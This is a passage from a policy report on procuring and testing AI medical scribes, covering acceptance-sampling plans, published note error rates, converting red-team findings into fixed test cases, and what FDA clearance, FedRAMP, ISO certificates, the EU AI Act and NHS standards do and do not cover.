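| A log of every attempt, including those with no failure, with a stated unit (prompt, conversation or visit) and the number of tries at each case | Failure rates and the rule of three |
| An anonymous code for each tester and team, with profession and specialty | The design effect, and gaps in the crowd's expertise |
| The product, exact version and test case for each attempt | Comparing products on the same cases |
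| The instructions, incentives, time limits and rule for ending the exercise | Deciding whether two rates measure the same thing |
| How each tester got each case: by free choice, or by assignment with known odds | Reweighting |
| Graders' verdicts on all reported failures and on a random sample of the other attempts, with error rates for each product | Correcting for false alarms and missed failures |
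| The share of testers who caught a planted fault | Interpreting a clean result |
| Every report before the removal of duplicates, with its type and the sorting rule | Good-Turing and Chao1 |
| The number of real visits of each kind, by language, specialty and difficulty | The operational profile |

The agency has to supply the last item itself, and should do so before the exercise so that the organiser can assign cases to match. Appointment and interpreter bookings would give most hospitals a reasonable first version, so the agency doesn't need patients' records.

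## Testing bids against fixed requirements

A red-team exercise looks for a product's weaknesses, while conventional test and evaluation starts from the agency's requirements. For a tool that summarises medical visits, conventional testing can produce a failure rate for the agency's own mix of patients, measured the same way for each supplier, which a crowd's findings rarely provide.

### Writing a measurable requirement

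Testers can't measure a requirement such as "Notes must be accurate." A usable requirement states what they will count, what qualifies as a failure, the test conditions, and how many failures are allowed. For the hospital network's AI scribe, it might allow serious errors in no more than 3% of unedited draft notes, tested on recordings that match the network's mix of visits. A serious error would be an invented, altered or missing statement that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. The definition includes missing statements because a scribe could otherwise pass by writing almost nothing.

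Grading instructions can affect the result more than the choice of product. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to find and check errors in the 565 resulting notes. They then reviewed 115 of the notes again under different instructions. Models told to dismiss any error they could defensibly dismiss flagged 27.8% of the notes, while one of those models, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, flagged 96.5%. Neither figure is the true error rate. If an agency publishes a 3% limit without its grading instructions, bidders cannot know what they must achieve.

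The requirements should specify whether a fact must appear in a particular part of the note. Fox and colleagues audited 40 reported omissions that their reviewers had dismissed, and found that ten were dismissed because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who checks only the allergy list before prescribing would miss an allergy that the scribe had put under family history.

### Choosing the cases

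The sample should have the same mix of cases as the operational profile. If 80% of the network's visits are routine, 15% involve an interpreter and 5% involve a contradictory history, a test with 500 cases would have 400 routine visits, 75 with an interpreter and 25 with a contradictory history. The agency should draw the visits at random within each group, with patients' consent, and use each visit only once so that the results are close to independent.

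A sample in these proportions can hide a serious weakness. A scribe could get one in five of the 75 interpreter visits wrong, using all 15 of its permitted errors, and still meet the overall limit. If interpreter visits matter to the agency, they need a larger sample and their own error limit.

Scripted visits are easier to obtain than recordings of real ones, but they may be too easy for AI scribes. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios with deliberate traps, and 18.3% of the resulting notes contained a verified error, compared with 43.4% for a set of recorded British consultations between real clinicians and actors. The two sets also differed in other ways, so scripting may not explain the whole gap. The British recordings are unsuitable for a hidden test because they are public, and any supplier could have tuned its product on them.

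### An acceptance plan for 500 notes

Suppose the agency plays 500 hidden recordings to each scribe and accepts a product if 15 or fewer of the notes contain a serious error. A product's score will depend partly on which visits happen to be in the sample. If p is the true share of notes with a serious error, and the cases are independent, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(500, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(500 − k), summed over k from 0 to 15

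where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k notes out of 500. The table compares this plan with two cheaper ones.

| True share of notes with a serious error | 500 cases, up to 15 errors | 100 cases, up to 3 errors | 60 cases, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99% pass | 98% | 55% |
| 2% | 95% | 86% | 30% |
| 3% | 57% | 65% | 16% |
| 4% | 15% | 43% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% | 26% | 5% |

The plan balances the supplier's risk, that a good product fails by chance, against the buyer's risk, that a bad product passes by chance. If the agency considers a 2% error rate good and a 5% rate unacceptable, the 500-case plan sets the supplier's risk at about 5% and the buyer's at about 2%. The result is much less informative about products with error rates in between.

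A stricter limit on the same cases lowers the buyer's risk but raises the supplier's. To lower both, the agency needs more cases. The 100-case plan has the same 3% limit, yet it accepts products with a 5% failure rate about a quarter of the time. Requiring a perfect score on 60 cases stops nearly all of those products, but it also rejects 70% of products with a 2% failure rate.

Allowing retakes weakens any of these plans. A product with a 4% error rate that may take the 500-case test three times, with fresh cases each time, has about a 39% chance of passing at least once. The solicitation should therefore specify when a supplier may retake the test. Missed errors also make the test easier to pass. If graders notice only four in five serious errors, a product with a 5% error rate scores like one with a 4% rate, and its chance of passing on a single attempt rises from 2% to 15%.

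The agency should report a range for each product as well as a pass or fail. A scribe that just passes, with 15 errors, has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 4.9%, so its true rate could easily be above the 3% limit. An agency that wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 3% could allow at most eight errors, and a product with a true rate of 2% would then pass only about a third of the time. The bidders' lawyers will probably read this part of the plan closely, so the solicitation should specify whether the 3% limit applies to the score or the true rate.

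Small differences between passing bids are too weak a basis for choosing one over another. If one scribe makes 8 serious errors and another makes 14, the gap is 1.2 percentage points, but if the results are independent, the interval runs from about −0.6 to 3.0, which includes zero.

As in a red-team comparison, every product should get the same cases and masked grading. For AI scribes, the recordings should also go through the same equipment. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former service members, sponsored a similar test. According to Federal Practitioner, 11 AI scribes and several human note-takers worked from the same five simulated visits, some of which included accents, background noise or a medical mask. Six raters scored the notes on a 50-point quality scale. The human notes scored higher on average in all five visits. The largest gap was in a case of back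 pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 and the AI notes averaged 20.3.

This was a fair way to compare scribes with people, but five visits are too few to estimate an error rate. Ontario used only two conversations when it tested scribes for purchase. The researchers also said that contractual limits prevented them from interpreting the results for specific vendors. A buyer needs vendor-specific results, so its test agreement should secure the right to use them. Such contests can lead to large purchases. Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech* reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) planned to use two companies' scribes across its health system after one had won its AI competition and the other had been a finalist.

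### What error rates to expect

Under the acceptance plan, a serious error rate of 2% is good and 5% is unacceptable. Published results suggest that current scribes would fail unless the agency defines a serious error narrowly.

In the most detailed study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from 25 primary-care consultations under 18 set-ups. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations, statements that the transcript didn't support, in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%). The notes also omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The reviewers classed 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning that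 they could change diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

A supplier could appear to meet a 3% limit comfortably by quoting the 1.47%, even though the limit applies to notes and the 1.47% is a share of sentences. These notes averaged about 29 sentences, and the 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions come to about 0.8 major errors per note. Even if many of these errors occurred in the same few notes, far more than 3% of the notes must have had at least one.

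That average combines good and bad set-ups. Asgari and colleagues used the same model throughout, yet changing its instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to none in one series of experiments. Adding a step that extracted facts before writing the note increased major hallucinations from 4 to 25 compared with an earlier set-up. This is strong evidence for testing the exact set-up on offer, but weaker evidence that the best set-up is safe. Each set-up produced only 25 notes, and no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The researchers also kept revising the instructions after seeing results on the same 25 transcripts, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new visits. They were improving their own product, and the model they used, GPT-4, is now several generations old.

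Newer results from finished products are no more reassuring. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 31.3% of notes overall, and in 21.3% of notes from the product with the lowest rate. The reviewers graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, meaning they would plausibly change clinical action or safety. One note halved a dose of paracetamol. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. That error could lead a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needed. Two clinicians who checked separate samples upheld 32 of 33 findings. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have prevented them from inventing identities and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the overall rate to 24.8%.

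*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of AI notes in real clinics had no significant errors, although a small number had errors that risked serious harm. Fox and colleagues note that the doctors in this pilot evaluated their own notes.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. These rates can't be ranked, because each study counted errors differently. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only two of which tested a model on data from outside institutions or populations.

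An agency can get a better starting point by having clinicians grade a sample of its own doctors' existing notes under the proposed rule. If they find serious errors in 6% of the notes, a 3% limit would require the scribe to make serious errors at half the doctors' rate. That might be a reasonable demand, but the agency should make it knowingly. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in human-written notes, so the doctors' rate is unlikely to be zero.

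The agency should then try the grading rule on one or two products during market research, with recordings it won't use again. If every product fails by a wide margin, the agency can restrict the 3% limit to errors in drugs, doses and allergies and set a separate limit for other errors, or it can decide not to buy yet. It has to make that choice before it sees the bids, because changing the limit afterward could determine which bidder wins.

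### Turning red-team findings into test cases

Crowdsourced red-team findings can become part of a fixed test, as the Pentagon promised for its medicine pilot. One failure from Fox and colleagues' study shows how this could work. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. Two of the three scribes recorded the thumb splint as treatment the patient had received.

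Suppose a nurse reports this failure during a red-team exercise. Someone first confirms it by replaying the recording several times. The organisers then look for the general fault, which here is that the scribe treated a withdrawn decision as final. They write variants that could trigger the same fault, in which a doctor corrects a dose halfway through a sentence or decides against a blood test, or a patient says "left knee" and then "right". A few variants should contain no correction, because otherwise a scribe could pass by ignoring the first thing anyone says.

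Before any product receives the cases, clinicians agree on what a correct note would contain, because a case they disagree on can't fairly count against a scribe. They might accept either a note that leaves out the splint or one that says the clinician considered it. Reaching agreement can be difficult. Rabotin (2026) describes a test in which researchers played two scribes five scripted visits in Spanish and English, with 20 deliberate interpreter errors, to see whether the errors would appear in the notes. If a patient says "three tablets" and the interpreter says "two", a hospital has to decide whether the note should follow the patient, follow the interpreter or flag the conflict.

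The new cases are deliberately unusual, so they need their own limit. Mixing them into the 500 ordinary visits would distort the failure rate, and 30 variants of one fault mostly measure a single weakness. The agency might require a scribe to handle at least 27 of the 30 corrections properly and report that result separately.

The source of the findings also affects fairness. If the crowd tested only one bidder's scribe, the cases will target that scribe's known faults and omit those particular to its rivals. An agency can avoid this by collecting findings from all the bidders' products, or from products outside the competition.

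Under M-25-22, agencies are supposed to keep data for independent evaluations where suppliers can't access it. This is hard to do with the test cases because many scribes run on the supplier's own servers, so the supplier receives the recordings as soon as the test begins. The agency can use the agreement to forbid the supplier to keep the recordings or train on them. It can also test all the bidders within a few days and hold back enough variants of the cases for a retest.

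The main advantage of a fixed set over a live crowd is that the agency can give the same cases to every bidder and run them again on a later version, whereas human testers learn and get tired. The agency can also show a losing bidder that everyone faced the same test. However, a fixed set tests for failures that somebody has already found, so it is less likely to reveal new ones. It also becomes less useful once suppliers know the cases. Schwartz and colleagues list leaked test data and tuning for leaderboards among the reasons that benchmark scores can exaggerate real performance. Replacing part of the set after each use slows this decline but prevents exact comparison with earlier results.

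### Whether agencies have the expertise

Many agencies are short of people who can write the requirement, design the sample and defend the calculations. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and interviewed officials there and at a fifth. Officials at all five reported limited access to technical experts and trouble deciding how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. GAO chose the purchases as examples, so they don't show how common such problems are across the government.

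The examples show how mistakes in the early steps cause problems later. VA staff buying a system to support decisions on veterans' benefits struggled to write effective evaluation factors because they lacked technical expertise. The Pentagon first funded Maven, a programme for analysing imagery with AI, without well-defined requirements, and officials found they couldn't hold suppliers accountable for weekly deliverables. They have since added performance requirements for follow-on contracts. They also award small contracts to several suppliers to test their products before making larger purchases. A hospital network could do the same. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to save time on an AI purchase, and then couldn't require the supplier to test the product after award.

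Agencies have also been slow to pass on what they learn. GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined required staff to record lessons systematically, and all four agreed to change this. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI called for a purchasing toolkit with evaluation criteria and standard contract clauses on testing, but the toolkit was reportedly still under development in September 2025.

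The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI and relies too much on supplier-led pilots. It proposes that suppliers submit their products to benchmarking before a contract is awarded, with Pentagon staff red-teaming them as part of the same process. This would give red-team findings a regular route into purchasing decisions, but the memo does not specify what score a product should need.

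Civilian agencies may get help sooner through an agreement NIST and GSA signed in March 2026 on evaluating AI for USAi. Besides the planned guidelines, NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises tools agencies can use to measure performance after deployment. GSA says NIST will also help it select and interpret benchmarks and test models within real federal workflows. Bordoloi's *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using the platform by June and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year.

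GSA staff told GAO that they already run leading models through a set of tests, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. A hospital could use the same method to compare versions. But NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist, so there is no standard pass mark for the hospital to adopt.

### Failures that nobody thought to require

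Critics object that fixed tests can miss whatever their designers failed to anticipate. Schwartz and colleagues argue that static benchmarks may hide failures that appear only in a particular setting or after longer use, and that benchmarks rarely define adequate performance for a given purpose. An agency can define adequate performance by setting its own limit, but the objection about hidden failures is harder to answer.

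Fox and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much a list of known errors would miss. They ran eleven searches, each for one known type of error, and a twelfth for anything else. The open search produced 196 of the 618 verified findings, nearly a third. Some of these duplicated findings from the other searches, and all but 41 fitted into established categories. But the published classifications the researchers used had no category for the withdrawn thumb splint, so a test built only from those would have had none either.

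A test can use fixed cases without a fixed list of errors. If the requirement covers any statement that could change diagnosis or treatment, and clinicians check each whole note against the recording, they can catch kinds of error that nobody had listed. This answers much of the objection and is a reason to define serious error broadly, even when the agency sets a stricter limit for errors about drugs and allergies.

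Broad grading still can't reveal a failure in a situation missing from the recordings. Suppose a scribe works well with one patient at a time but merges the histories of twins when a parent brings both to the same appointment. If none of the 500 visits involved siblings, the scribe could get a perfect score despite this fault. A paediatric nurse in a red-team exercise might think to test for it within minutes.

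For this reason, the agency should run at least one red-team exercise before it publishes the solicitation, while it can still add twins to the test cases and the requirements. If a tester discovers the problem after bids arrive and the published criteria don't cover it, the agency would normally have to amend the solicitation and let bidders revise their offers.

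## What certificates and authorisations cover

When a buyer asks for test results, a supplier may instead offer a clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States; a federal security authorisation; or a certificate from an auditor of international standards. A supplier could hold all three, and its AI scribe could still record a fifteen-milligram dose as fifty. Whether any of these covers that error depends on what its issuer examined.

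### Medical device clearance

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. Most AI devices have reached the market through 510(k) notification, a route for moderate-risk products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a product taking this route must be "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, based on its intended use, technology and performance testing. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology.

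Clearance is stronger evidence than most certificates because a regulator has examined a particular product for a stated medical use. The manufacturer also has continuing legal duties, such as reporting adverse events. But the amount of testing behind a clearance varies, so a buyer should read the decision summary.

In December 2025, FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan set by their clinician. Patients can type or talk to it. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reports that an LLM handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm controls the dosing. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* does not mention an LLM, and it marks both non-clinical performance and clinical studies "not applicable". FDA did review a study of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, along with a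 risk analysis, cybersecurity information and software tests across anticipated scenarios. The summary reports no adversarial testing and gives no figure for how often the app misunderstands patients.

That may have been enough for this product. FDA compared it with an earlier insulin system, the fixed algorithm limits what the LLM can do, and FDA's reviewers see more than the public summary contains. Still, a hospital buying the app should test the conversation itself, because a misheard blood glucose reading leads to the wrong dose even when the algorithm calculates correctly.

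Officially, FDA has not yet authorised any generative AI device. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive this after August 2026, by which time FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices. UpDoc presumably doesn't count because its dosing function isn't generative. If a supplier says FDA has cleared its generative product, the buyer should ask which function FDA cleared.

Some other FDA labels can be mistaken for approval. A breakthrough designation gives a company priority and closer contact during review but doesn't authorise the product. FDA gave one to a patient-facing generative AI application from RecovryAI in March 2026. A pilot called TEMPO lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. A supplier can truthfully advertise the designation or its participation in the pilot before FDA has decided whether its product is safe and effective.

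### Why many scribes and chatbots need no clearance

In 2016 Congress removed five kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) lists them as administrative support for a health care facility, general wellness, electronic patient records, the transfer or display of data, and some decision support for clinicians.

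There is a good case for treating a scribe that only drafts notes as administrative support. The law firm Covington writes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA has previously signalled that some clinical documentation software falls into that category, but considers FDA's view of the full range of such tools unclear.

Software that advises clinicians can escape regulation through the decision-support exclusion if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in its current version of 29 January:

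- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from devices such as heart monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

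The FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail the last criterion, because clinicians have too little time to check it and people under pressure rely too much on automated suggestions.

A small added feature can turn exempt software into a device. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and proposes a diagnosis for the radiologist to review, if only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the same software also analyses the image, it is a device that FDA would expect to oversee. A scribe that lists treatment options for asthma might be exempt, but an added feature that reads patient information and warns of possible sepsis would be a device. A buyer should therefore ask about each function separately.

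Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. But MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots, which many people ask about their health, don't currently fall under FDA's oversight. FDA regulates software based on its intended use, and the makers of general assistants usually don't market them for medical purposes. A hospital network that licenses such an assistant and lets nurses ask it about doses may therefore be using a product that no device regulator has examined for that purpose. Covington adds that FDA's guidance doesn't directly address medical chatbots for clinicians.

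The developer usually makes the first judgement about whether its software is a device, and FDA may never review the software, so "exempt from FDA regulation" is not a favourable verdict on a product. "Enforcement discretion" means FDA has chosen not to enforce requirements, so it doesn't show that anyone tested the software either.

Suppliers have good reason to keep their products exempt from FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer for device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" with administrative products until the agency clarifies what it requires. When a buyer in the United States chooses an AI scribe, the supplier may be the only one to have tested whether its notes are correct, so the buyer's own test may be the only independent one. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told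 the same outlet that large academic hospitals scrutinise AI tools closely. A small public clinic may not have the staff to do so.

### FDA's proposals for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments.

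The paper still matters to buyers because it would make adversarial testing part of a device review. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's reasoning that the range of possible inputs and outputs "may be too large" for traditional testing to be practical. The agency proposes assessing a device somewhat as the medical profession assesses a doctor, with standard examinations first and then observation in practice.

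Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten elements of the examination. One covers adversarial prompts, hidden instructions, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift outside the device's purpose. Refusing too often also counts as a failure. Other elements cover calculations such as weight-based doses, consistency when testers repeat or rephrase a question, and performance across accents and dialects. Testers would examine the finished product as configured for use, because FDA does not consider testing the underlying model alone sufficient.

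Examinations would come with "clinical confirmation". This could mean replaying real patient data, running the device silently alongside normal care, using actors as patients, having clinicians judge real cases, or conducting a prospective study. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering letting independent organisations maintain the test data and do parts of the assessment.

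FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly favours the trade because premarket studies are expensive and examine only one version of a product. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. Lenz also objects that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should derive its pass marks, a problem agencies also face when they write a requirement. The trade would make clearance weaker evidence for a hospital when it buys the product, which is when it most needs that evidence.

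The paper acknowledges that documentation tools may not be devices, so many scribes may remain outside the scheme even if FDA adopts all of it. But a hospital can use the ten elements as a checklist for its own test without waiting for FDA.

### Security authorisations

GSA's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies. An independent assessor typically examines how the provider controls access, encrypts data, fixes vulnerabilities and responds to incidents. Many agencies can then reuse the results. Agencies can also issue their own approvals, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*.

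According to GSA (2025), FedRAMP gives priority to conversational AI for routine use by federal workers if agencies want it, it is on GSA's main purchasing schedule, and the provider can meet the requirements of 20x, a newer and faster process, within two months of qualifying. GSA's *AI in action* (2025) said that the new policies would also let AI providers enter the process without an agency sponsor. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its API and ChatGPT Enterprise had reached FedRAMP's Moderate level.

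FedRAMP levels such as "Moderate" reflect how much damage a security failure could do, whether it is a leak, an unauthorised change to data or an outage. They don't rate the risk of medical advice. FedRAMP's reasons for listing ChatGPT Enterprise for priority included its enterprise features and its separation of customers' data. A hospital couldn't use either to judge whether the model gives the correct maximum dose of paracetamol.

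At the Moderate and High levels of FedRAMP's traditional process, assessors carry out penetration tests, a form of adversarial testing in which specialists try to break into the system. The 20x process relies more on automated evidence. Under either process, an AI scribe that records an allergy the patient doesn't have has not breached any security control.

Authorisations also apply only to systems inside a defined boundary. If a scribe company builds on OpenAI's authorised service, OpenAI's authorisation doesn't cover the company's own servers, which may hold the recordings. The buyer should ask for a diagram of where the audio, transcript and note travel, and compare it with the authorised boundary.

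The agency then decides whether to grant its own authorisation to operate. Federal law requires agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, but the authorising official must still consider the agency's setting, including its user accounts and connections to patient records. This is mainly a security decision, so a hospital may know nothing about its AI scribe's error rate even after the scribe is authorised.

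### Management standards and hospital certification

AI suppliers often cite two international standards in their bids. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how it manages AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) helps write the standards but doesn't issue certificates. The supplier hires a certification body, preferably one that a national accreditation body has approved. The certification body's auditors check documents, interview staff and sample records. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller audits in between.

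ISO/IEC 42001 requires a supplier to assess its AI risks and the effects of its systems on people, assign responsibility, monitor performance and correct problems. It sets no maximum error rate, so a company selling an AI scribe could measure omissions carefully, decide that one serious omission in ten notes is tolerable, document the decision and still pass the audit. The certificate does give the hospital reason to expect that records of the measurements exist, so the hospital should ask for them.

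Neither standard requires a crowd of clinicians to attack the product. ISO/IEC 27001 requires suppliers to manage technical vulnerabilities, and many commission penetration tests to do so, but the auditor examines the management system and doesn't usually repeat the tests. Both standards let the supplier define what its certificate covers, so a certificate for its London headquarters may exclude the team that builds the scribe. The buyer should read the scope statement and the "statement of applicability", which lists the security or AI controls the supplier has adopted and its reasons for leaving others out.

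The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, including those of the Veterans Health Administration. It has a programme that concerns the buyer more than the supplier. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on responsible AI use. The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, continuing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The partners said playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

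A certificate of this kind would be evidence that a hospital has sensible procedures for choosing and monitoring its AI tools, but not that any particular tool works. The guidance encourages hospitals to validate tools locally and monitor them. This could include red teaming, but the guidance doesn't require it. A supplier that advertises its customers' certification, or its own membership of the coalition, hasn't provided a test result.

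### Europe and England

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American rules by setting legal requirements for the AI product itself. If a medical device containing AI already needs outside review under EU device law, a notified body also checks the AI requirements. Notified bodies are organisations that national governments have designated to assess products. Suppliers of most other high-risk systems, such as those that triage emergency patients or assess eligibility for public health services, do their own conformity assessments. An AI scribe that only writes notes may fall outside both groups.

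High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Suppliers must test them against metrics and thresholds set in advance and, where appropriate, protect them from attempts to manipulate their behaviour. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for the most capable general-purpose models, and the model's developer is responsible for it. This requirement can therefore apply to the LLM inside a scribe without anyone adversarially testing the scribe itself.

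The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for those on medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the requirements for medical devices are not yet compulsory in December 2026, so a buyer shown a certificate of conformity now should check whether it refers to the AI Act or only to the older device rules.

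The same ambient scribe could be administrative software in the United States but a medical device in England. Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance, a tool that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise a visit probably is, and needs at least Class I status, the lowest level of device regulation. However, manufacturers of most Class I devices declare their own conformity and register with the regulator, so Class I status does not mean that an official tested the tool's notes.

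The clinical safety standards are probably more useful to a buyer. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to appoint a qualified clinician to oversee safety, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. DCB0160 places similar duties on the hospital that installs the product. The hospital can add each confirmed red-team finding to its hazard log, whereas American purchasing rules have no formal place for such findings.

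Suppliers must also meet NHS criteria for data protection, technical security and ease of use. These criteria have included a recent outside penetration test, but no equivalent rule requires clinicians to try to make the scribe produce a dangerous note. NHS England has since opened a registry where suppliers certify their own compliance, so a hospital still needs to read the hazard log and safety case behind an entry.

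### Certificates compared with red teaming

Certificates and red-team reports differ most in scope. An assessor works through written criteria, while a nurse in a red-team exercise can try anything. But the nurse is unlikely to notice that the supplier keeps old recordings on an unencrypted server, which a security auditor should catch.

Certification isn't always more independent than a red-team report. The FDA doesn't work for the manufacturers whose devices it reviews, but it relies heavily on data they supply. Companies pay their own ISO auditors, who work under accreditation rules meant to limit the conflict of interest. A Class I declaration comes from the manufacturer alone. Red-team reports vary just as widely, from a supplier's in-house exercise to one that an agency directs.

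Written criteria make certification easier to repeat than crowdsourced red-teaming. Two competent auditors with the same scope should reach broadly similar conclusions, while different crowds may find quite different faults even if each finding is reproducible. This consistency helps an agency treat bidders equally. It can announce that every bidder needs a certain authorisation and check each one in minutes.

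Certificates also tend to have more legal force than red-team findings. A company can't lawfully market a device that needs clearance until it has been cleared, and a federal agency can't properly run a system without authorisation. ISO certificates are voluntary unless a contract requires them. A red-team finding usually has legal force only if a contract provides for it.

All this evidence goes out of date. The Congressional Research Service describes FDA's system as evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely unchanged, which suits a hip implant better than a hosted LLM. A supplier can change a model after either management certification or red-teaming. The certificate can remain accurate through several model changes because it concerns the company's procedures, but a red-team report goes out of date soonest because the faults it describes belong to one version.

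Hospitals have good reason to rely on certificates where they apply. Few could afford to inspect a cloud provider's data centres, and fifty separate inspections would be wasteful. If every hospital must test everything itself, patients at the poorest hospitals will get the least protection. A certificate also places responsibility on a company that can control the product. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals have asked FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

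These advantages depend on someone checking the certificate, and Ontario approved some AI scribe suppliers that had not provided their security reports. A more basic limitation is that many certificates cover only a process or a security boundary. A company can follow its procedures and protect its servers while its scribe turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain". Device clearance and the EU's high-risk rules come closer to covering whether an answer is correct, but many scribes need neither.

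A hospital network can accept a current FedRAMP authorisation instead of doing its own inspection of the provider's cloud, and use the money it saves to pay clinicians to check notes.

### Harms covered by each certificate

"Process only" in the table means the issuer checks whether an organisation has a way to manage the harm but sets no limit on how often the harm may occur.

| Certificate or status | Stolen or exposed patient data | Wrong or missing clinical content | Worse results for some patients | Manipulation through prompts |
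|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | Partly, through a cybersecurity review | Yes, for the cleared function and within the evidence submitted | Varies with the evidence | Not routinely; under discussion for generative AI |
| Exemption from FDA device rules | No | No | No | No |
| FedRAMP authorisation | Yes, inside the authorised boundary | No | No | Only where it causes a security failure |
| Agency authorisation to operate | Yes, in the agency's own setting | Not normally | Not normally | If the official asks for such a test |
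| ISO/IEC 27001 | Process only | No | No | Process only, as a security risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process only | Process only | Process only | Process only |
| Joint Commission programme | Process only, at the hospital | Process only, through monitoring | Process only, through bias assessment | No specific requirement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, through cybersecurity requirements | Yes, through accuracy requirements; the Act sets no general pass mark | Partly, through data requirements | Yes, where appropriate to the risk |
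| NHS scribe requirements | Yes, including penetration testing | Partly, through the hazard log and safety case | Partly, if the safety case covers it | Only where it causes a security failure or appears in the hazard log |

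## Trying the system in real clinics

A field trial tests a scribe together with the doctor, who has a few minutes to check each draft before the next patient. Fixed tests and most certificates leave the doctor out. The tests measure the scribe's drafts, and the certificates cover how its supplier works.

### Setting up the trial

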